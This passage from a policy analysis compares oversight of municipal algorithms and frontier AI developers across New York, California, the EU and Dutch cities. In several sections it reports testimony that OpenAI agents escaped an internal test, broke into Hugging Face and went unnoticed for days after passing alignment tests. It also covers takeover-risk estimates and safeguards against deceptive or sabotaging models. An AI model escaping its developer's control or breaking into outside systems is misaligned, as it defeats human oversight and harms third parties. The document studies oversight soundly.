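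The six-person accountability office was due in June. City Hall said in July that work on it was moving ahead, but McDonough reported in late August that City Hall had announced nothing further. According to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026), the city officials due to attend the Council's major AI hearing in October came from the technology office, its cyber command, the consumer protection department and the emergency management office, with nobody from the accountability office.

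The new office, which Gutiérrez's announcement calls independent, is more secure than de Blasio's officer because a mayor cannot repeal a local law. But a mayor can leave its posts empty, which has much the same effect as repeal, and the June deadline passed without any visible consequence for City Hall. The office would be harder to neglect if someone outside the administration chose its director.

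### Approval before use in Seattle and Oakland

Seattle and Oakland gave their elected councils the power to block a system. Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance and Oakland's 2018 ordinance generally require a city department to get the council's approval before it acquires or uses a surveillance technology.

In Seattle, the department first writes a report on what the technology does, how it could affect civil liberties, what data it collects and who will see the data. It holds a public meeting, and a working group of residents adds its own assessment before the council votes. In Oakland, the proposal goes to a Privacy Advisory Commission, also made up of residents, which has 90 days to make a recommendation. Oakland's council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.

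Both cities also had to review technologies that departments were already using, but they handled delays differently. Seattle let departments keep using a technology while they waited for approval, so a slow review mainly affected the residents under surveillance. The city had nearly 30 technologies to review, did not approve the first of them until 2019 and was still working through the list in 2022. Oakland's ordinance requires a department to stop using an existing technology if the council has not approved it within four meetings of first scheduling it, which makes a slow review a problem for the department.

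Oakland's rule is better if the list of covered technologies is short. San Diego passed a similar ordinance in 2022 and found that it covered more than 300 existing technologies. In 2023 its council gave departments three more years to get them approved, because otherwise they would have had to switch off equipment that nobody objected to.

Councils seem to refuse outright only rarely. In October 2024 Seattle's council approved police cameras and a centre for watching the footage live, although most of the residents' working group had opposed the plan. In December 2025 Oakland's council approved a contract for licence plate readers that its privacy commission had declined to recommend. Councils more often attach conditions. When Seattle expanded its cameras in 2025, its council required police to switch them off for 60 days if federal authorities legally demand footage for immigration enforcement.

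These votes do not show that the ordinances failed. Voters can remove a council member who approves an unpopular camera, but not a police captain who buys one. The votes also leave out any purchases that departments never proposed because they expected a public fight, and nobody can count those. Still, residents who hoped a vote would keep surveillance out have mostly gotten limits on how police use it instead.

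A council can also approve a device without considering the software inside it. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019). They thought the ordinance's detailed descriptions and public meetings would suit algorithms too, but found notable cases in which city employees did not realise that a technology they were reporting relied on an algorithm. A council might then approve a camera without discussing how often its software misreads number plates.

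| Overseer | Who runs it | Resources | Can it demand information? | Can it block a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's task force, 2018–19 | Mayor's appointees, with city officials as chairs | Volunteers | No | No |
| Algorithms officer, 2019–22 | Mayor | One post in the mayor's operations office | Only with the mayor's backing | No |
| Technology office, since 2022 | Mayor | A large department with many other duties | Annual reports from agencies | No formal approval step for AI |
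| Office of Algorithmic Accountability | Mayor's administration | Six budgeted posts | It must assess agencies' tools | Unclear |
| Seattle and Oakland councils | Elected members | Departments' reports and residents' advice | Yes, before approving a technology | Yes, for surveillance technology |

### The hearing of 5 October 2026

New York's Council does not vote on individual tools. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, but seldom does. In August 2026, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* noted that Menin, who had become speaker in January, had talked about the power for eight months without using it. The target of a subpoena can fight it in court, and a defeat would weaken later attempts. Subpoenaing the mayor's agencies would also damage relations with City Hall. These risks help explain why the Council has mostly responded to missing information about city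 algorithms by passing another reporting law.

Menin used the power on a company instead. In mid-September she invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which was formed by the merger of Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI. Stan (2026) describes what followed in *'These firms owe it to the public'*. Meta agreed to send someone, while Google and Anthropic declined. Menin authorized subpoenas for the four companies that had not agreed, to be sent on Monday 28 September. OpenAI and Google accepted the day before, and Anthropic accepted late that night. SpaceXAI did not answer, so Menin sent it her first subpoena as speaker (Tissera, 2026, *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*).

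The threat was therefore enough to get three of the four companies to attend. SpaceXAI still stayed away on 5 October, and Menin planned to go to court, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026).

The hearing brought together all 51 council members as a single committee for the first time since 2022. It lasted just over ten hours, and 106 people spoke, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). None of the invited chief executives represented their companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

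Three former researchers spoke against the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). Coxon thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

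Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk, and none of them could. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know the chance and didn't think it mattered whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those would be acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

Dwyer's answer was more defensible than that, because nobody can reliably calculate the number, and Coxon's and Turner's estimates are informed guesses. But she went on to say that companies should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. The Council would have learned more by asking to see OpenAI's case for the model it was training and asking who outside the company had the power to reject it.

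Kokotajlo's testimony was more useful in this respect because it concerned events an investigator could check. He said that OpenAI's agents had reached the open internet during an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI took days to find out. The agents had scored reasonably well on alignment tests beforehand. The city's Public Advocate, Jumaane Williams, also asked a good question in *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026): which guardrail would the companies resist most, and why?

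SpaceXAI finally appeared on 16 October. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reported that a former employee, Devin Kim, told the Council that only three of the company's 200 technical staff had worked on safety training while he was there. Kim says the company fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. The company's witness, a government affairs manager, testified that she did not know about his dismissal or allegations. Menin said she had used Grok to make a sexualized image of herself within seconds, and the witness offered to have the safety team look into it.

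Carmen De La Rosa, who now chairs the technology committee, said the companies had been unable to answer basic questions about privacy, guardrails, whistleblowers and the risk of AI acting on its own. The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’ De La Rosa on SpaceXAI* (2026) adds that the committee planned follow-up letters and more legislation. Written demands for documents would probably produce more information than another hearing. With SpaceXAI's staffing records, the committee could quickly confirm or disprove Kim's figure, even if the company's witness didn't know the answer.

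### What a city can compel from a developer

The Council had published ten AI bills before the first hearing and was still considering them in late October. Menin's main bill would ban companies from selling or deploying an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it and a person could shut it down with a "kill switch". Others would give whistleblowers a share of fines and let residents sue when weak safeguards allowed someone to misuse a model. Another would require city contractors to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.

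The contractor bill has the strongest legal basis, because a city can set conditions on what it buys. If OpenAI wants to sell ChatGPT to city agencies, the city can demand incident reports, test results and a right to end the contract, and the company can decline the sale if it dislikes the terms.

A city can also regulate how businesses treat people within its limits, as New York did with hiring tools. On 12 November the Council passed Menin's ban on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set an individual customer's price. Companies such as Uber had argued against it (Tissera 2026, *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council*). The law governs a transaction with a customer, so the city does not have to know how anyone trained the software.

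Controlling the development of a frontier model is much harder. Most of the work takes place in other states, and New York City has no inspectors who could enter a laboratory in San Francisco. The main bill avoids part of this problem by regulating sales in the city. But a validator would need the developer's cooperation to examine the model, and the developer could offer New York customers an off switch while the same model kept running everywhere else. The bill would also let private validators keep products out of the city before anyone has agreed on how to validate those products.

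State and federal governments may limit what a city can order. California's SB 53 overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not pass its own, even though several of the companies are based there. In New York, companies could argue that the state's RAISE Act already covers the subject. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Trump administration set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws. Colorado, its first target, gutted its law five weeks after the suit.

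Menin argues that cities should act when the federal government does not, and she points out that New York already regulates barber shops and nail salons. This is a good argument for rules about selling AI to New Yorkers. It is less persuasive for supervising how a developer trains a model, because a city inspector can close a salon but may have no such power over training done elsewhere. The Council's most valuable power over frontier developers is probably compelling testimony. In September, even companies that had declined an invitation came to answer questions under oath.

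### Who oversees the frontier developers

| Overseer | Resources | Can it demand information? | Can it delay or stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them on other work | Yes, including documents and access to models | Yes, in the EU, but it does not approve each model |
| California's emergency services office and attorney general | SB 53 sets no staffing level | Developers must send incident reports and risk summaries | No, under SB 53 |
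| New York State's new office in its financial regulator | Fees from large developers | Developers must file disclosures and incident reports from 2027 | No, under the RAISE Act |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Only by agreement with the developer | No |

The AI Office is by far the strongest of these. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, or once the provider knows that it will, which can be well before release. If the office evaluates a model and finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or require the provider to withdraw or recall it.

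In practice, the office would find it hard to act before a release. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice normally send their full safety report by the time the model goes on sale, so people will usually be using the model before an official has read the report carefully. The staff figure also includes people who fund research and promote European AI rather than enforce the law. The office has to compete for specialists with companies that pay several times a civil servant's salary.

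Under SB 53, California's overseers mostly receive information. The Office of Emergency Services collects developers' reports, and the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking the law or its own safety framework. Neither can use the law to order a developer to hold back a model because it looks dangerous.

New York's new office may become more capable, because the amended RAISE Act lets it write rules and charge developers for its costs. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has experience giving orders to companies it supervises. In February 2023, the department ordered one of them, Paxos, to stop issuing a digital currency linked to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Paxos did. The department has no similar power over AI models. If the office learns that a developer plans to release a dangerous model within days, it can only warn the public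 and ask the company to wait.

The federal testing centre has some of the best technical knowledge but the least authority. Voluntary testing works well when a company wants help with a flaw, but it can't make a company act if the company disagrees with the result or has promised its investors a release that week.

### Whether an overseer should be able to delay a release

The case for a power to delay is that some mistakes cannot be undone. A city that discovers a bias in its shelter score can switch the score off and reconsider the affected families, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back from everyone who has copied them. Fines and lawsuits come too late to reverse the release, and a company in a close race may risk a fine if being first is worth more.

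A power to delay releases would also help an overseer that rarely used it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed to testify without the Council having to subpoena them. A testing centre that could delay a release would probably get earlier access and faster answers too.

The companies argue that government approval would slow useful work and help foreign competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be a disaster, according to Gioino. Delay does cause harm. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, and each month of waiting leaves those flaws open to attackers who use other tools. A government could also abuse its approval power to hold back a company that had criticised it or help one that had not.

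Early tests would also make mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous flaw, and that an overseer's test catches eight of them but wrongly flags nine of the 90 safe models. The overseer would delay 17 models, nine of them by mistake. If each delay lasted a year, the overseer would lose its political support before the tests improved. The nine mistakes might be justified if each delay lasted only 30 days and the test stopped eight dangerous releases.

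American merger law offers a way to keep the delays short. Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they have to go to court to block the deal. A frontier overseer could similarly hold a model for 30 days if it gave written reasons, but would need a judge's approval to hold it longer. This would avoid Seattle's problem of a review that takes years, and it would make the government prove its case. Judges would need technical advisers, and some would be too willing or too reluctant to approve longer holds.

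A rule about releases would still miss some of the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so there was no release to delay. An overseer would also need the power to suspend tests and internal uses. That power is more intrusive and harder to use well, because the overseer would first have to find out that the test was happening. By Kokotajlo's account, OpenAI itself did not know about the break-in for days.

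## Finding violations and imposing penalties

An overseer can penalize only the violations it knows about. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has been able to fine employers under Local Law 144 since July 2023, but it has mostly waited for the public to report violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. The audit called the system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

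### The comptroller's audit

The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed staff at the department, the technology office and the city's Commission on Human Rights, and read the department's procedures. They also tried to file complaints themselves and rechecked a set of companies that the department had already reviewed.

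In two years the department received two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). One reason may be that 311, the city's helpline, misdirected callers. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that auditors made 12 test calls to 311 about a problem with a hiring tool, and only three reached the department. Eight were sent to the state's Labor Department, and in the last case the operator told the caller to complain to the employer. The sample is small, but sending job applicants back to the company that rejected them is a serious fault.

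The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. DLA Piper reports that the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or its arrangement to get technical help from the technology office.

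The 17 potential violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, so they do not show that half of the 32 companies broke the law. But the sample probably made compliance look better than it was, because the department took the companies from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed employers with published audits. All 32 had therefore at least tried to comply. The review could not have found an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing, which is a worse violation and may well be more common.

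Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council on 26 June 2025, in the last week of the audit period, that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the de Blasio administration had given it no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the department would continue with an "education-first approach". The complaint about resources is fair, since the Council gave a technical law to an agency that mostly polices shops and employers, but it does not explain why the department did not use the technology office's help.

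### Why two complaints mean little

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied on complaints for that evidence, and rejected applicants can rarely see anything to complain about. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who has investigated hiring software. "Job-seekers are none the wiser," she said, because they are rejected, hear nothing, or go on to the next round without knowing why.

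The Council tried to deal with this by making employers tell candidates about the tool. But an employer that breaks the notice rule also hides the violation, so the candidates who learn of the tool are mostly those applying to employers that follow the law.

A city can learn almost nothing about the number of violations from the number of complaints it receives. Suppose 500 employers use covered tools illegally and each rejects 1,000 people a year. If 1% of those 500,000 people find out that software screened them, 5,000 could complain. If 5% of them know the city has a law about it, the number falls to 250, and if one in ten of those bothers to call, it falls to 25. At the rate the auditors measured, about six of the calls would reach the department. These percentages are guesses, but they show that a city with half a million victims could receive only a handful of complaints. It could also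 receive a handful if nearly every employer complied.

The city also splits complaints between two agencies. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's slides for auditors, *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, say that the department refers discrimination claims to the Commission on Human Rights. This makes legal sense because the commission enforces the city's discrimination law. But an applicant who suspects a tool is biased will naturally describe the problem as discrimination, so the department, which checks for missing bias audits, may never investigate.

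A missing audit is easier for an inspector to find than for an applicant. The Washington Legal Foundation similarly warns employers that violations often come to light only through structured reviews. An inspector could choose 200 large employers at random and ask each what software it uses to screen candidates, how recruiters use the output and where the audit is. The law already allows the department to do this.

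### What has changed since the audit

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, and a system to track each complaint from the first call to the outcome. It also said it would consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits every year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

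The department declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the auditors found. These refusals matter more than most of its promises, because better call routing will help the few people who already know enough to call, but the department will still hear nothing about employers whose applicants don't know about the software.

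Within weeks of the audit, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead the department. Mamdani also expanded its budget and staff. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that in Levine's first few months, the department won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in civil penalties against an employment agency that charged illegal fees, and reached a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms. None of the cases it describes concerned Local Law 144.

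In November WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. The department now has a research and analytics division for complicated investigations, so Mayuga's explanation about missing expertise is less convincing than it was. Yet by early December 2026, a year after the audit, the city appeared to have announced no fine under Local Law 144. Investigations take time and some may be under way, but they cannot deter employers who don't know about them.

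The Council has mostly responded with more institutions and research. In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office inside the department, with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. Local Law 25 of 2026, New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The portal would solve the helpline's routing problem, but neither measure requires employers to disclose whether they use a covered tool.

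### When silence is the cheaper choice

Local Law 144 sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of illegal use is a separate violation, according to the vendor guide *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. An employer that uses an unaudited tool therefore risks fines of up to $44,000 over 30 days and about $546,500 over a year. Each failure to notify a candidate is also a separate violation, so a company with thousands of applicants could in theory owe millions.

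Those sums are large compared with the price of an audit, but an employer deciding whether to comply will also consider its chance of being caught and what publishing the result could cost. Suppose an audit costs $20,000. An employer that expects a good result has no other large expense. Another employer has tested its tool privately and expects an impact ratio of 0.6 for women. It estimates that publishing this ratio would raise its chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by five percentage points, which adds $100,000 to the expected cost of complying.

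| | Good result expected | Poor result expected |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of complying | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Chance of a fine at which complying becomes cheaper, if the city charges a full year ($546,500) | 3.7% | 22% |
| Same, if the city charges 30 days ($44,000) | 45% | Complying is never cheaper |

The employer with the good result saves money by staying silent if it thinks its chance of a full-year fine is below 3.7%. The employer with the poor result saves money by staying silent even when a full-year fine is much more likely than that. If the city would fine it for only 30 days, it saves money even when it is certain to be caught.

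The example leaves out some reasons to comply. Many companies obey laws without calculating the odds of being caught, and a missing audit could look bad in a discrimination case. The employer with the poor result could also replace its tool, which is what the Council would want. But it could avoid paying for either the audit or a replacement by rewriting its hiring policy so that the tool falls outside the law's definition.

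Some companies seem to have reconsidered publishing their audits. Columbia News Service cited a tracker showing that 25 companies had posted audits and two had later removed theirs. Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* describes an informal search that found surprisingly few audits from the city's 20 largest employers. Neither report shows that the companies were hiding bad results, since a company might remove an audit after it stops using the audited tool.

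Random checks would give employers more reason to comply than a larger maximum fine that nobody pays. If the department examined one in ten large employers each year and fined violators for the full period of the violation, complying would be cheaper than violating the law for any employer expecting a good audit result, but not for the one expecting 0.6. To get that employer to comply, the city would need to fine deliberate concealment more heavily or collect the audits itself so that it would notice a missing one.

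### How a frontier breach could come to light

A frontier developer faces much the same choice when something goes wrong inside the company. It can report the event and risk an investigation, or it can decide the event doesn't meet the legal definition.

In the first serious test of incident reporting, SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody can therefore fall outside the law, even though it shows that a model can escape its developer's control. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

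OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had little to lose by then, because its incident was already public. A broader definition would still be useful, because it would require the next developer to report a similar event before anyone outside noticed.

Employees are a better source of evidence than anyone the city's hiring law can rely on, because an engineer may see a failed safety test and the manager's decision to ignore it, while a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. Chen reported that before October's hearing, Council Speaker Julie Menin said whistleblowers were "why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". She gave too little credit to academic research and the companies' own publications, but former employees supplied some of the hearing's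 most specific evidence.

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer who works on a coding product and sees a colleague disable a safeguard may not qualify. General California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, so the title's "illusion" is too strong, but an employee would need a lawyer to work out which law applies.

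The law protects eligible employees only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, not if they go to a journalist or a city council. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and update the reporting employee every month on their response. This could fix problems quickly in a company that wants to know about them, but in other companies it gives managers an early warning that an employee is unhappy.

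The European Commission's AI Office has run a confidential online channel for reports about AI developers since November 2025. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employees outside the EU may be unsure whether that protection would help them. This is a weakness because most of the leading developers' staff work in the United States.

Regulators can open their own inquiries, but so far they have tended to do so after an incident makes the news. After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In November 2026, New York's attorney general created a unit to protect residents from AI harms, as Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reported, about six weeks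 before the RAISE Act takes effect. A specialist unit could read developers' filings closely enough to notice inconsistencies before journalists do.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while empowering government bodies to verify the companies' claims. The statute clearly reflects that trust, but it gives officials no routine right to inspect a developer's records, so verification depends largely on whether they use the general investigative powers they already have.

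### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect, when the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project read OpenAI's safety framework as requiring special safeguards for any such model against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation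 especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

OpenAI argued that the protection applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

The reply has two weaknesses. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also clarified its promise when it needed the narrower reading, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original text was unambiguous.

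None of this proves a violation. The framework may always have meant what OpenAI says it meant, and its drafters' notes could help show that. The attorney general, unlike an outside group, can demand those notes. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It appears not to have announced any finding, lawsuit or penalty in the ten months since.

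Confidentiality is normal during an investigation, and fair to a company that may have done nothing wrong. But the long silence leaves every developer unsure whether an ambiguous promise is a good defence. If it is, the safest course under SB 53 is to write a vague framework. Without punishing OpenAI, the attorney general could discourage this by publishing guidance that a developer should clarify any ambiguity in its framework before a release and publicly explain the change.

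### Frontier fines and developers' revenue

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

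| Developer's annual revenue | SB 53 maximum for one violation, as a share of revenue | RAISE Act maximum for a repeat violation, as a share of revenue | EU AI Act maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the threshold for a large developer | 0.2% | 0.6% | €15 million |
| About $13 billion (OpenAI in 2025) | 0.008% | 0.02% | About $390 million |
| About $400 billion (Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2025) | 0.0003% | 0.0008% | About $12 billion |

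The maximum SB 53 fine for one violation is $1 million, which OpenAI took in about every 40 minutes in 2025. Suppose adding a missing safeguard would have delayed a release by a week and cost the company 1% of that week's revenue, or about $2.5 million. Paying the fine would have been cheaper than waiting. Several violations would cost more, but SB 53 does not spell out how to count them. If a court treated each day of a month-long breach as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to about $30 million.

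A developer has more to fear from the lawsuit itself than from the fine. The attorney general could obtain internal messages, customers and investors could read them, and other states could use them in their own cases. For a company that sells its products partly on safety, a court's finding that it broke its safety promise could cost far more than $1 million. But the threat of a lawsuit deters developers only if the attorney general is willing to sue, and a small maximum penalty gives a busy office less reason to spend years on a difficult case.

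The EU's fines are large enough to matter to any developer. The Commission can fine a provider as much for withholding documents or refusing access to a model as for breaking the Act's main rules. Local Law 144 would work better with a similar rule. But the Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, and nobody yet knows how close to the maximum it would go.

States can sue AI developers without a frontier AI law. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on the public. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing safety warnings. The state relies on its consumer protection law and on older grounds such as negligence, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land (2026)).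 That is a hundredth of SB 53's maximum, but consumer cases can involve many violations, and 1,000 violations at that maximum would total $10 million.

By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have announced a penalty under any frontier AI law. SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, and the Commission had been able to impose fines for four months. The RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. New York City's hiring law had produced no penalties either at the same stage, and two years later the department was still citing the lack of complaints.

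## Cases in which oversight changed or ended a system

Several cities have shut down contested software without anyone paying a fine. Rotterdam and Amsterdam gave up models that selected welfare cases for investigation. Police in Los Angeles and Chicago dropped lists of people they thought likely to be involved in violence, and New York City took down a chatbot that had told business owners they could break the law. Critics had attacked all of these systems before they ended, but most of these cities also had a new mayor, a tight budget or a national scandal, any of which can end a system.

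### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and interviews some of them each year to check that they still qualify. In 2017 it began choosing some of the interviewees with a model from the consulting firm Accenture. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1 based on 315 pieces of information, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city selected about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year.

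In April 2021 the city's court of audit, an independent body that can only make recommendations, reviewed how the city used algorithms. In Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), the auditors warned that the fraud model could produce biased results, for example by using low literacy as a proxy. A model that penalizes poor reading can single out immigrants without using their nationality. The auditors also found that the city had not properly organised responsibility for the model, and that people called for an interview could not find out what part it had played. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations, but within days a trade union and a civil rights group, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), urged the council to stop profiling people until it was clear whether this was lawful.

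Rotterdam stopped using the model within a year, although accounts differ on the date. Braun and colleagues put the suspension in mid-2021, while Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) puts it late that year. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, gives an end date of February 2022.

The audit is the most likely trigger, since it came first and the city had accepted its advice, but other factors probably contributed. The city told Braun and colleagues that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. Reporters working on an earlier investigation, Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, had obtained the source code. And in January 2021 the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, which probably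 left few Dutch politicians willing to defend another fraud algorithm.

Journalists later learned much more about the model than the auditors had. After nearly two years of records requests and negotiations, the city gave Lighthouse Reports the trained model, its code and its performance reports. The city refused to release the training data but later accidentally disclosed real rows of it in the code of a web page that displayed charts.

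The journalists published their analysis in March 2023. In one test they invented a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, whom the model ranked 16,815th out of 30,000. Changing him into a woman raised the ranking by 4,542 places. Having two children added 2,134 places, a recent break-up added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. This put her at about 28,700, above the 27,000 mark beyond which people risked an investigation. Across the real cases in the training data, the model rated parents as high-risk slightly more than twice as often as people without children.

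In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks found problems in 20 of every 100 cases, the model would find them in 30. One expert called this "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the gain is small for a system that treated single mothers this way. The journalists could not show whether parents or women really broke the rules more often, because the city would not release that information.

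Some later accounts credit this investigation with ending the model. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) says that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 after the report, but its own table gives the model's years of service as 2018 to 2021. The journalists may have helped to end work on a successor. In June 2023, three months after they published, the city told its council that it had paused work on a new model (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers*, 2023). The city later abandoned that work because it could not rule out bias.

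The register entry also shows why access to the model mattered. The city stated in the entry that the algorithm did not process information such as age. The journalists, who had the model, found that being young raised a person's score more than anything else.

Nissewaard, a smaller municipality near Rotterdam, stopped using its welfare-fraud software after the research institute TNO found that it gave different results for the same input, according to a government answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021). This case is simpler because officials can argue for years about what counts as bias, but inconsistent results are very hard to defend.

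### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid these mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over from caseworkers the decision about which new welfare applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes unusually careful preparation. The model used only 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The developers chose a type of model that let staff see how it reached its results, and asked outside experts and the city's privacy officials to review it.

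The team also tested the caseworkers for bias by comparing how often each group came under suspicion without good reason. Hardly any government runs such a test before it replaces people with software.

| Who or what did the flagging | Groups more likely to face a mistaken flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First version of the model, May 2022 | People with non-Western nationalities (nearly twice as likely as Western nationals) and men (14% more likely than women) |
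| Adjusted version | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
| Adjusted version in the live pilot, 2023 | Dutch nationals and women |

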